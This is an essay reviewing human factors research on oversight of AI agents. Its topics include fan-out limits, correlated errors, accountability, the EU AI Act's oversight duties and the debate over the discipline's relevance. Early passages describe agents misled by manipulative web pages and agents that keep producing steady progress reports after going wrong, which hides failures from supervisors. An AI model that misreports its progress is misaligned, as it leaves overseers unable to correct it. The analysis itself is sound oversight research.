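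A shared weakness also makes agreement between agents less informative. If three agents each make independent errors in 10 per cent of cases, a majority vote is wrong in 2.8 per cent. If they always make the same errors, the vote is wrong in 10 per cent, and the supervisor sees a unanimous answer every time. Shared errors may come from outside the model, for example from a web page that misleads every agent that opens it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examines agents on interfaces designed to manipulate users, including when a person can approve or veto the agents' actions.

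Agents may also influence one another. For example, one agent might misread a contract, and another might use its summary in a letter to a customer. A supervisor who corrects the summary still has to find the letter and anything else based on it, which adds to the interaction time. Restoring the old files does not reverse the effects of a letter that has already been sent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists such lasting effects outside the system separately from errors that spread between steps.

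The most serious difference may be that an agent can keep working after it has gone wrong. Olsen and Wood's simulated robots stopped when they hit an obstacle, so it was easy to see when they were no longer doing useful work. An agent with a mistaken plan may produce files and progress reports as steadily as one with a good plan, leaving the supervisor with no sign that its neglect time has run out.

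### What supervising agents is like

In interviews with 12 people about their everyday use of AI, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users could describe lapses in their oversight but might not recognise them as they happened. In the same project, 36 people then completed programming tasks with a coding agent whose output was correct, visibly failing or silently flawed. The silently flawed output is the important test for fan-out, because a visible failure at least shows the supervisor where to look.

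Counting only the time spent on corrections makes supervision look easier than it is. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports short interventions of 23.9 and 13.8 seconds by people working with web agents. Yet participants were neutral on whether the agent CowPilot had helped them finish faster, and were more positive about a version that did not need continuous monitoring. Someone who watches an agent for ten minutes to make a 24-second correction has spent the full ten minutes on it and could not have properly supervised a second agent in that time.

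According to the paper, the agents also did not ask for help on their own initiative. An agent that stopped to ask when it was unsure would need less watching, but only if its confidence matched how often it was right.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* identified four kinds of work that developers do to oversee agents: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the result. Setting limits and planning take time at the start but can let a developer leave the agent alone for longer. The developers also used shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which saves time only if the tests cover what matters.

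Systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. In 1,000 cases, that is 96 extra reviews, or eight hours of work at five minutes each. An employer who compares only the accuracy figures would not know to budget for the extra reviews.

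Someone without time to check everything must choose what to check. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) models this choice mathematically for social scientists who use language models. For each step of a project, the researcher divides their effort between checking that step and overseeing the project as a whole. The model accounts for how close the step is to what the language model learned in training, and it does not assume that every step needs a human check. A researcher might spend little time on a routine file format conversion and much more on an unusual definition of poverty.

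Laboratory studies of situation awareness now also cover people who supervise mixed fleets. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people monitored hazards for ground and aerial vehicles using visual information, tactile information or both. They rated their own awareness in a questionnaire. Such ratings are convenient for comparing displays, but Endsley's review gives reason to doubt that they reveal who has missed a hazard.

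None of these studies establishes a safe number of agents per person. In *Your parallel Agent limit* (Osmani, 2026), a software engineer advises developers to find their own ceiling and recounts a remark by the programmer Simon Willison that running four agents in parallel left him exhausted by 11 in the morning. This is personal testimony, but it points to a limitation of the fan-out formula, which treats the last five minutes of attention in a day as equal to the first five.

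### Beyond one person and one machine

Fan-out accounts for several machines but only one person. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) argues that most models of human–automation interaction are even narrower, with one person, one machine and one well-defined task. In an emergency, several teams and many machines work on tasks that affect each other, and the goals may change partway through.

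The article faults both the Fitts list and the levels of automation for neglecting the situation in which people and machines work. The Fitts list compares fixed abilities, but what a person or machine can usefully contribute depends on the situation. The levels assume that a machine can produce sensible options for a person to choose from. But in a study of military transport planning, Roth and colleagues found that the machine's options were usually out of date because circumstances and the commander's priorities kept changing. Planners considered a wider range of solutions when they could adjust the machine's assumptions and add their own options.

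Learning systems also make oversight harder at the lower levels, where a person approves or vetoes what the machine proposes. Go and chess grandmasters have sometimes been unable to tell in time whether a computer's move was brilliant or a mistake. At the upper levels, the machine acts without approval, which is risky because it can also fail. The article concludes that people and machines will need to solve problems together more often, instead of one supervising the other.

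It draws on three ways of describing such work. Distributed cognition, a theory Edwin Hutchins developed from his observations on a US Navy ship, treats thinking as something people and their tools do together. Ten people and their instruments fixed the ship's position, and no single person determined its course. When the gyrocompass failed, the team reorganised the work. The theory of joint cognitive systems, from Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, treats people and machines as a single unit and is concerned with how that unit stays in control when something unexpected happens. Self-organisation describes how teams change their structure without a central plan, as crews on aircraft carriers do when they switch from a strict hierarchy to informal groups.

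These theories are better at describing work than at telling a designer what to build. To guide design, the article proposes cognitive work analysis, which has five parts: the work domain, the activities, the strategies, the organisation of the work, and the skills that workers need. It starts with work domain analysis, in which the analyst describes what the system is for and everything that could help or limit it, whoever does the work, instead of listing the steps of a task.

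Ambulance dispatch, which the article uses as a hypothetical example, shows how this works. An analyst might describe it at five levels.

| Level | Ambulance dispatch |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Get medical help to people who need it |
| Priorities | Treat the most urgent cases first, respond quickly, keep some ambulances free |
| Functions | Assess emergencies, assign crews, find routes |
| Capabilities | First aid, resuscitation, travel across different kinds of ground |
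| Resources | Crews, vehicles, equipment, roads, open land |

Reading down the table shows how the system can achieve something, and reading up shows why a resource matters. Suppose one caller reports a broken leg and another a heart attack. Ambulance A, whose crew is trained in first aid, is four minutes from the heart attack. Ambulance B, whose crew can resuscitate the patient, is 11 minutes away. Software that matches crews to injuries would send A to the broken leg and B to the heart attack. A dispatcher might send both to the heart attack, so that somebody arrives seven minutes sooner, and let the broken leg wait.

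The analysis shows the designer that urgency can justify more than one ambulance per patient, so the software must let the dispatcher assign two and then replan the rest. It does not determine which choice is right for the dispatcher. The analysis also covers routes that nobody foresaw. If a driver finds the road blocked and crosses a golf course, the software should calculate a new route from there rather than keep directing the driver back to the road. The table already includes "open land", whereas a list of steps based on past journeys would probably not include a golf course.

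*The machine as a partner* describes a more practical attempt to design people and machines as one system. Its method, PRODEC, starts with scenarios of how the work should go. People then do the work in simulations, which lets designers find functions nobody had planned. Its developers have used PRODEC on virtual assistants for fighter pilots and describe the method as work in progress. They also recommend tools that keep people flexible, such as the "undo" command in a word processor. A reliable undo command for an AI agent would make late corrections easier, at least until the agent did something irreversible.

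Wider models do not remove the limit on people's attention. Three people and seven agents form 45 possible pairs, and if every pair may need to coordinate, people could spend more time coordinating than they would have spent supervising. A designer would still need to decide which actors must know about each other's work. Because the article's example is hypothetical, it supports the claim that a network describes dispatch better, but not the claim that a control room designed this way would save more patients.

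### Testing the methods on an imagined system

Human factors researchers have also asked whether their methods would work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to match people across most intellectual tasks. *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems* (Salmon, Carden and Hancock, 2021) examines what fifteen categories of human factors method could contribute to the design of Prometheus, a fictional AGI invented by the physicist Max Tegmark, because there was no real one to study. It concludes that every category could contribute, although some methods would need extending.

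Task analysis might need extending for general systems, because a general system could choose its own intermediate goals and an analyst could not list its steps in advance. The analyst might instead specify which resources the system may use and which results it must avoid. Tests of awareness would be difficult to extend because a language model's answer to a question about the situation may not reflect what determines its next action.

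Work domain analysis needs less adaptation because it does not depend on a fixed sequence. In *It’s risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) applied it to a hypothetical combat aircraft controlled by AGI to identify risks. An analyst could use the same table of purposes and resources to ask what would happen if the aircraft pursued one priority at the expense of the others.

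A thought experiment is enough to show that a method has a gap, such as when task analysis requires a list of steps that nobody can supply. But it cannot show that a method would find the dangers of a real system, because the author decides how the fictional one behaves. The finding that all fifteen categories were useful is also hard to interpret, since a stricter test would have allowed some to fail.

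Researchers can now run such a test on real agents. They could give several teams the same agent before its release, have only some of the teams use work domain analysis, and count how many of the agent's later failures each team predicted. Salmon and colleagues wanted work on the methods to start immediately because they expected AGI to have enormous consequences, good or bad. That is a reason to start early, but a developer cannot use it to choose which of the fifteen methods to start with.

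### Who should answer for the result?

If ten people and their instruments steer a ship together, it is not obvious who should answer for a collision. In *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence*, Grote uses a definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. A person is accountable when they must explain and justify their conduct to somebody who can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Grote argues that accountability should match control, because otherwise people answer for events they could not influence. In her account, control also requires that people can see what the system is doing and predict what it will do.

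A city council might use AI agents to decide 400 housing benefit claims a day, with one employee to check them. If each check takes five minutes, the employee can do 84 in a seven-hour day, or 21 per cent of the total. If 2 per cent of the decisions are wrong, there are eight errors a day. An employee who checks claims at random and catches 80 per cent of the errors in them will find one or two of the eight. By Grote's principle, this employee should not have to answer for errors in claims they had no time to open.

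| Party | What it controls | What it could fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Employee (the user) | The claims they have the time and information to check | Careless checks and errors they knew about but did not report |
| Council (the deploying organisation) | Staffing, training, appeals and the decision to use the agents | Errors that got through because nobody had time to look |
| Developer | The model, its tests and the information that users see | Untested changes and known weaknesses it did not disclose |
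| Regulator | Rules, inspections and penalties | Unclear rules and warnings it ignored |

The boundaries are harder to draw when two parties each hold part of the knowledge needed. Grote points out that organisations that commission AI are usually accountable for supplying good training data, but often know too little about how developers validate and update a model to understand what good data require. Developers may not realise how hard such data are to provide. In the benefits example, the council might hand over old decisions without marking those reversed on appeal, and the developer would then train the agents to repeat them. A contract could require the council to mark reversed decisions and the developer to test the agents on them, so that each is accountable for a task it can carry out.

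The developer of a learning system cannot predict every output but can measure how often the system is wrong. The developer could therefore answer for a stated error rate, such as no more than 2 per cent of decisions, even without being able to foresee the error in one resident's claim. That resident still needs a correction and perhaps compensation, which the council can provide without first proving that somebody was careless.

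A more difficult objection is that matching accountability to control could reward organisations for giving up control. A council that bought an agent nobody could inspect might claim that the agent's errors were beyond its control. But the council had control when it chose to buy the agent, run it on 400 claims a day and employ one person to check them, so it can answer for those choices.

Fan-out therefore matters for accountability as well as safety. If tests show that one person can supervise four agents and an employer assigns 20, the employer has decided that most of the work will go unsupervised, even if it names the employee as the "human in the loop".

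### What does Article 14 require?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits, so the council's agents would be covered. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, through measures that suit its risks, autonomy and context. The provider, usually the developer, builds these measures into the system where technically feasible, and may also specify others for the deploying organisation to carry out.

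Under the final text, the system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its abilities and limits, watch for faults, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires the deploying organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

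These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as decisions on benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 14 divides responsibility for oversight broadly as Grote recommends, since the developer makes oversight possible and the deploying organisation carries it out. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, examine what this means for a system that reads prostate scans. When the system is highly confident that a scan shows no significant cancer, its answer becomes the final diagnosis. All other scans go to a radiologist. The hospital must assign competent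 overseers, monitor the system and report risks, but Shojaei and colleagues find that guidance on human oversight remains limited.

No radiologist routinely sees the scans that the system closes by itself, so a button that overrides the system is no use for them. The hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of the closed scans. If they found no missed cancers in 300, the hospital could be 95 per cent confident that the system missed a cancer in fewer than about one in 100 closed scans. Shojaei and colleagues cite one estimate that such triage reduces radiologists' workload by 12.5 per cent. At that rate, the system would close 300 of about 2,400 scans, and reading all 300 would use up the time saved by closing them. The hospital might accept a smaller sample once it had grounds for confidence.

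*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) criticised the drafts of the Act for requiring effective oversight without explaining what makes it effective. Overseers may lack the necessary skill or have reasons not to use it. For example, a benefits officer whose manager counts completed claims has an incentive to approve the agent's decision quickly. The final law addresses part of this criticism by requiring that overseers have competence, training, authority and support, but it sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch and no maximum number of systems per person.

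One defence of this vagueness is that the same law covers prostate scans, benefits and job applications, and a single ratio of people to machines would not suit all three. Laux himself accepts that a general law may not be able to include much more detail while no standards for effective oversight exist. In 2023 the European Commission asked the EU's standards bodies to write standards that include procedures for human oversight, and these standards could be more specific than the law.

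The right to override can also conflict with safety. The European Parliament proposed that overseers should not interfere where this would increase the risk or make the system perform worse, but the final article does not include that exception. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, people who worked with an AI that was better than them at the task did worse on average than the AI alone. An organisation could satisfy the article's wording by giving every employee an override button and still get worse decisions, unless it also found out which employees use the button well.

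Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. His six principles include collective decisions, limited terms for those who hold power, and transparency. The rule that two people must confirm a remote identification fits the principle of collective decisions. If each person misses 30 per cent of false matches, and they judge independently, only 9 per cent will get past both. But if the second person can see that the first has agreed, the figure could be much closer to 30 per cent.

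An organisation could test whether its oversight works before the law applies to it. The council could insert cases with known errors into the employee's queue and record what share the employee catches at 40, 60 and 80 checks a day. If the share falls sharply between 60 and 80, the council knows roughly how many claims one person can check in a day. It can then employ more people or let the agents decide fewer claims.

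## Is the human factors discipline equipped for this work?

Whoever runs the council's test must understand how attention fades over a day of checking and know the model well enough to plant the kinds of error it makes. Human factors courses have long taught the psychology of attention, but for years they taught little about machine learning.

The early research literature was small too. Hannon and colleagues searched Engineering Village, a database of engineering publications, for items matching both "machine learning" and "human factors". They found 2 for 1998, 19 for 2008 and 86 for 2018. Of the 31,349 items for 2018 that matched "machine learning", about one in 365 also matched "human factors".

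Hannon and colleagues take the increase as evidence that machine learning increasingly influenced their field. The number of matches grew 43-fold in twenty years, but they give the total for machine learning only for 2018. If that total grew more than 43-fold over the same period, the share concerned with human factors fell. The search is also crude, because it could count a computing paper that mentions human factors in passing and miss a study of pilots and neural networks that uses neither phrase.

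The human factors literature on AI still looked thin in 2023. In *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence*, Grote went through recent volumes of the journal *Ergonomics* and found few papers about AI as something that learns and acts autonomously.

### What should human factors students learn?

Hannon and colleagues, most of whom teach human factors, say that the readings on automation in their courses cover "first generation" ideas, such as the Fitts list and Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. They make eight proposals for updating the courses.

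| Proposal | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Data science | Learning with and without labels, and how to test a model on data it has not seen |
| Programming | A scripting language such as Python, MATLAB or R |
| Types of model | When to use each type, taught through real examples that show its limits |
| Optimisation | An explanation for students without advanced mathematics |
| Usable machine learning | How to frame a problem, follow the training and display the data |
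| Critical reading | Knowing which questions to ask on a machine-learning project |
| Requirements | Student research on turning users' needs into choices of data and labels |
| Joint systems | Student research on combining people with machine learning |

Psychologists could contribute most on optimisation, even though it may look like the least promising topic for them. Training minimises an error measure that somebody chose, and a student who understands only this can ask what the measure leaves out. For example, a measure for a hospital alarm that counts missed cases and false alarms equally leaves out the work of the nurse who has to answer every alarm. Hannon and colleagues also suggest having students solve one problem several times with different definitions of the labels, such as different rules for labelling returned purchases.

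In 2020, Hannon, Rantanen and several of the same colleagues held a panel, *The Education of the Human Factors Engineer*. They asked whether lessons from earlier automation still apply, how much machine learning an engineer needs to know to play a relevant role, and how to teach it in a field that has often not emphasised quantitative skills.

Chignell and Zhang (2021), in *Reshaping Human Factors Education in Times of Big Data*, surveyed 101 practitioners, found support for teaching data science and machine learning, and concluded that courses need to include both. Practitioners are a good source on what their jobs demand, but a survey of opinions cannot show that graduates with this training design safer systems. Researchers could test this by giving trained and untrained graduates the same flawed system and comparing how many of its problems each group finds.

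Engineers probably need less programming now than they did then, because coding agents can write much of an analysis script. Knowing which questions to ask has become more important, since someone must still notice when the script addresses the wrong question. Yovanoff, Hayna and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating uncharted waters*, led a panel on how human factors practitioners in health care use language models in their own work, and the common pitfalls. These practitioners now face the same risk of automation bias as the people they study.

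### Four views of the discipline

Human factors researchers worried about their influence well before the current debate about AI. *A strategy for human factors/ergonomics* (2012) said the discipline had great potential but had to do better at showing its value to the people who shape systems. In 2019, Emmenegger and Norman complained that the discipline "has long had great potential".

**Grote says the field has been "strangely quiet".** She suspects that researchers' high standards of evidence make them timid about new issues. She wants them to speak up sooner, because rejecting a true finding can do more harm than accepting a false one. She also wants them to turn ethical principles into design principles. For example, the European Commission's expert group on AI called in 2019 for "human agency and oversight", which is too general for a designer to build from. For the council's benefits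 agents, that principle might become a rule that no refusal takes effect until an employee has opened the claim, and a limit on how many claims one employee handles in a day.

Grote's other main proposal is that the discipline work on whole organisations as well as screens and controls. Personnel managers who use AI to filter job applicants, for instance, have struggled to avoid biased decisions, usually without help from human factors experts. These experts could explain to developers how people judge applicants, and to managers what data the system needs. She suggests expressing the discipline's concerns in terms of risk management, which developers, managers and regulators all use.

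De Winter and Eisma (2024) argue in *Ergonomics & Human factors* that the field is fading, and they list five problems. They say that researchers use poorly defined terms, design experiments to produce papers, and share little data, that industry ignores their work on automation, and that other disciplines and technology companies are taking over their subject. They are criticizing academic research, and they accept that older design handbooks and methods such as usability studies have proved their worth.

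Their clearest example is driving simulator research. In hundreds of studies, an automated car gives the driver five to seven seconds' notice to take over. According to de Winter and Eisma, almost no car on the road worked that way. Drivers of partly automated cars often get about one second of warning or none, while driverless taxis stop and call a remote operator. The Tempe crash fits this criticism, because Uber's car gave its driver no useful warning. De Winter and Eisma argue that researchers kept using the simulator set-up partly because a doctoral student can complete such experiments on time.

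De Winter and Eisma recommend repeating classic experiments, sharing data, justifying measures and spending less time on bureaucracy. After their article drew ten commentaries, they replied in *Ergonomics and human factors* (2025) that researchers must also learn new skills and adopt data-driven AI methods. They had already written that it would be acceptable for a field such as computer science to absorb human factors.

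Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, argue that the field is vital and accuse de Winter and Eisma of picking evidence to suit their case. They point to detailed human factors guidance in aviation, medical devices, space flight and nuclear power, and to companies that earned returns of 10 to 500 per cent on human factors programmes. It is hard to estimate a typical project's return from such a wide range, and companies are probably more willing to publicise a success than a failure.

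Endsley and Sasangohar concede that industry uses human factors unevenly, that many academics still rely on laboratory studies of undergraduates, and that the field should have a firmer place in AI development. They blame weak regulation, cost pressure and managers who have never heard of the discipline. They propose stricter peer review, more consistent university training, more research in real workplaces and stronger requirements for human factors in new systems.

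The commentary *Whither Human Factors in the Era of AI?* (2025) also defends the field against two articles in *Ergonomics* that seem to question its purpose and necessity. Other responses were mixed. In de Winter and Eisma's summary of the ten commentaries, some authors cite growth in China, Latin America and Africa. Shorrock and Cebola report a shortage of specialists in air traffic control and related sectors as accredited courses close, and Walker and Greening say the criticism was not bold enough.

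In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that the concept of human factors is itself at fault. They say the discipline treats people as unreliable machine parts and tries to reduce the variation in how they work, when systems function only because people vary what they do. They cite a study of operating theatres where a new monitor did not suit patients on heart-lung bypass. Before each operation, staff had to connect cables, label channels, zero the sensors and rearrange the display. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to recreate it every time.

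Hollnagel and Dekker support the argument with a simple model of a machine. The machine has a set of internal states *S*, accepts a set of inputs *I* and produces a set of outputs *O*. Two rules fix its next state and its output:

$$\lambda: S\times I\to S,\qquad \delta: S\times I\to O$$

If a user enters something outside *I*, the machine may ignore or misinterpret it. Designers therefore have to assume that users will always choose one of the expected inputs, which means treating users as machines. A language model, however, accepts any sentence. It will rarely ignore what a user writes, but it may still misinterpret it, and a fluent answer makes the mistake harder to notice.

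Their argument is a useful warning about jobs that designers have only imagined, but variation can also be dangerous. Bomber crews varied their performance when they sometimes pulled the wrong lever, and Chapanis helped them by making that less likely. Hollnagel and Dekker accept that variation should stay within limits but don't explain how to set them. They advise asking workers what obstacles they face and what makes the least sense about how they have to use a system. The council could ask its employee which checks they skip and why.

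The discipline's critics disagree about how to fix it. De Winter and Eisma want more measurement and warn that systems thinking can produce untestable claims. Hollnagel and Dekker want researchers to spend more time learning how work looks to the people who do it.

### Do members and regulations measure influence?

De Winter and Eisma say that membership numbers, conferences and regulations measure activity, which may have no effect on safety or efficiency. They describe a cycle in which a company introduces a technology, something goes wrong, researchers help write new rules, and members of the discipline then cite those rules as proof of its influence. They also cite a survey by Salmon and colleagues in which 18 human factors scientists and practitioners rated their field's impact at an average of 4.95 out of 10. De Winter and Eisma think even this rating is too generous, but the group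 was small and could have underrated its field as easily as overrated it.

De Winter and Eisma are right about membership, since a society can grow without changing any products. But their complaint that European rules have delayed AI products implies that regulations do affect companies. Their objection is really that the effect may be harmful. Endsley and Sasangohar have a stronger case where a regulator tests products before approving them, because a company must then change a design that fails. A rule has much less effect when nobody enforces it, as Uber's ban on phones showed.

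Researchers could measure the discipline's influence by comparing medical devices before and after the user tests that regulators expect. They could count the design changes that followed and check whether errors in hospitals fell.

The argument over Tesla is hard to settle without such data. De Winter and Eisma wrote in 2024 that sales of automated cars were rising with no sign of a significant increase in fatal accidents, despite the discipline's warnings. Endsley and Sasangohar reply with recalls and documented deaths. Neither side gives accident rates for Autopilot and manual driving in similar conditions, and Endsley and Sasangohar say nobody has accurate data for that comparison. Both sides also draw on the same survey of Tesla drivers. De Winter and Eisma cite the drivers who felt more aware, while Endsley, in her article on the ironies of AI, stresses those who reported complacency.

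### Do the old principles still hold?

Much of the dispute concerns situation awareness. De Winter and Eisma cite a meta-analysis by Bakdash and colleagues that found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and task performance. Endsley and Sasangohar object that the meta-analysis did not account for which aspects of awareness should affect which aspects of performance. They cite Endsley's review of 243 studies, which found an average correlation of 0.46 for objective measures. Endsley also devised one of the measures in that review.

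The practical difference is smaller than the argument suggests. If awareness and performance each follow a normal distribution and have a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, the chance that someone with above-average awareness also performs above average is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The chance is 58 per cent for a correlation of 0.26 and 65 per cent for 0.46, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. With either correlation, an employer could not choose safe supervisors from an awareness score alone.

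De Winter and Eisma also doubt that situation awareness is a distinct thing. Many kinds of self-rating have correlations with performance of between 0.2 and 0.5, so low awareness may be hard to tell apart from distraction or forgetfulness. They raise a similar objection to mental workload. In textbooks, workload is distinct from a task's demands, a person's effort and their performance, yet the most widely used questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, has questions about all three.

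A designer can often avoid this problem by using the answers to specific questions. If most nurses cannot say how much insulin a pump is giving, the display needs work, whether or not anyone calls the result low situation awareness. This is close to de Winter and Eisma's recommendation to describe exactly what one measured and claim no more.

They go too far when they suggest that neural networks trained to satisfy users could make explanatory theories unnecessary. Participants in Buçinca's experiment least liked the designs that best reduced over-reliance, so a company that tuned its product only to user ratings would tend to reject those designs. The company needs some account of over-reliance to know that it should measure more than ratings.

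Older research can also suggest what to look for in newer systems. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) uses human factors research to explain why generative AI sometimes makes people less productive. The tools can interrupt users, disrupt how they organise their work, and make easy tasks easier but hard tasks harder. The proposed remedies include continuous feedback and a clear division of tasks, both familiar from earlier work on automation. The physicians who followed ChatGPT's bad advice are further evidence that automation bias occurs with machine-learning systems as well as rule-based ones.

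Some of the old advice, such as parts of the Fitts list, is outdated. Grote considers mental models, situation awareness and function allocation still relevant, but says researchers must update them for AI. She adds that current knowledge is not enough to settle how to match control with accountability when many parties are involved.

### Are other disciplines doing the work?

De Winter and Eisma found that about 12 of the 134 papers in the 2024 proceedings of Robotics: Science and Systems, a leading robotics conference, had "human" in the title, and that the proceedings cited little human factors research. Endsley and Sasangohar see the growing links with robotics and computer science as a success for a field that has always drawn on several disciplines. Both views can be right, because roboticists may study people more than they used to without reading human factors research.

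The field closest to human factors is human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. Professional bodies from the two fields jointly organised the first major conference on human–computer interaction in 1983, but the fields then grew apart. Human–computer interaction has focused more on ordinary software users, while human factors has focused more on trained operators of hazardous equipment.

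Human–computer interaction researchers have produced much of the experimental evidence on how people use AI advice, including Bansal's work on explanations and Buçinca's on over-reliance, but these experiments usually involve short, separate decisions. Human factors researchers have more experience with licensed operators, long periods of monitoring and realistic simulators, such as the one in which Jamieson and Skraaning tested nuclear crews. Finding out whether an employee can supervise four agents for eight hours requires both kinds of expertise.

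*The European commitment to human-centered technology*, written before the EU finalised its AI Act, warns that the neighbouring field of human–computer interaction has five years to take on the questions the law raises or it will lose its role in decisions about AI.

It matters little to the public which discipline does the research, unless one repeats another's mistakes. Grote says that research on explainable AI has reinvented ideas such as mental models and supervisory control, and has distorted some human factors principles in the process. For example, a developer who has not read the older research may assume that a better explanation is enough when the overseer's real difficulty is staying attentive.

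### Can machine learning help to study people?

Human factors researchers have also begun to use machine learning as a research method. De Winter and Eisma have used language models to classify interview answers and have explored trying out questionnaires on imaginary respondents. In their 2025 reply, they tested whether a model could judge the design of aircraft instruments.

De Winter and Eisma used a classic experiment that Walter Grether published in 1949. Grether gave 176 people a paper test in which they read nine designs of altimeter, the dial that shows an aircraft's height, and he recorded their errors and the time they took. De Winter and Eisma gave pictures of the dials to Google's AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored each dial from 0 to 100 on eight statements about the design. They repeated this 475 times, with the dials and statements in random order, and averaged the scores.

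The model's ratings correlated strongly with both the errors and the reading times from 1949. De Winter and Eisma suggest that designers could use AI to predict the results of some experiments before recruiting participants. They followed their own advice on openness by publishing *Data and Code for the paper "Ergonomics and human factors"* (2025).

The result is promising but rests on only nine dials. Repeating the ratings 475 times makes each average more precise without adding new designs. With nine independent cases, even a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.59 to 0.98. Grether's study may also have been in Gemini's training data, in which case the model could have been recalling which dials people misread. De Winter and Eisma leave open how deeply it understands a dial from a picture. A stronger test would have the model rank newly drawn dials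 before anyone has tried them, then compare its ranking with people's errors. Even then, the result would apply only to reading dials on paper, whereas a pilot has to read them while flying.

*Identifying Critical Contextual Design Cues Through a Machine Learning Approach* (Cummings and Stimpson, 2019) describes a machine-learning reanalysis of an experiment in which 55 pedestrians decided when to cross in front of a simulated self-driving car. The car had either no display or one of three on its front grille. Two advised pedestrians whether to cross, and the third showed the car's speed. A conventional analysis of all the participants had found that the displays made no difference to how soon they decided. Only 12 per cent said they had used the displays, although 46 per cent thought self-driving cars should have them.

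Because an average over all participants can hide an effect on some of them, Cummings and Stimpson looked for the kinds of people who relied on the displays. They used decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, in this case about traits such as extraversion and openness. One method classified 42 per cent of the participants as relying mainly on the displays. Within this group, those who crossed in front of the car decided in 3.33 seconds with the speed display and 3.44 seconds with the advice displays, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.040). Cummings and Stimpson say this would put a pedestrian about four feet further from the oncoming car, which is roughly how far a car travels in 0.11 seconds at 25 mph.

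Cummings and Stimpson tried three tree-building methods, which disagreed about which traits mattered. The methods were 67, 62 and 51 per cent accurate, and they continued with the most accurate. If 42 per cent of people rely on the displays, always predicting "does not rely" would be right 58 per cent of the time, so the best method was only nine percentage points better. Cummings and Stimpson acknowledge that the choice of algorithm can change the result, and they recommend using the approach in addition to ordinary experiments.

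Cummings and Stimpson used the same decision times to help choose the group and then to test it, which further weakens the significance test. Even if a display had no effect, some pedestrians would decide faster with it by chance, and the display would seem to help a group made up of those pedestrians. Choosing people by personality makes the selection less direct but does not remove the problem. Cummings and Stimpson also call the group "early adopters", though the experiment did not follow anyone long enough to see what they adopted.

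The analysis suggested that some people cross sooner when a car shows its speed, a hypothesis the original experiment had missed. To test it, researchers would need to recruit new pedestrians, use personality scores to predict who will benefit, and then measure how quickly they cross.
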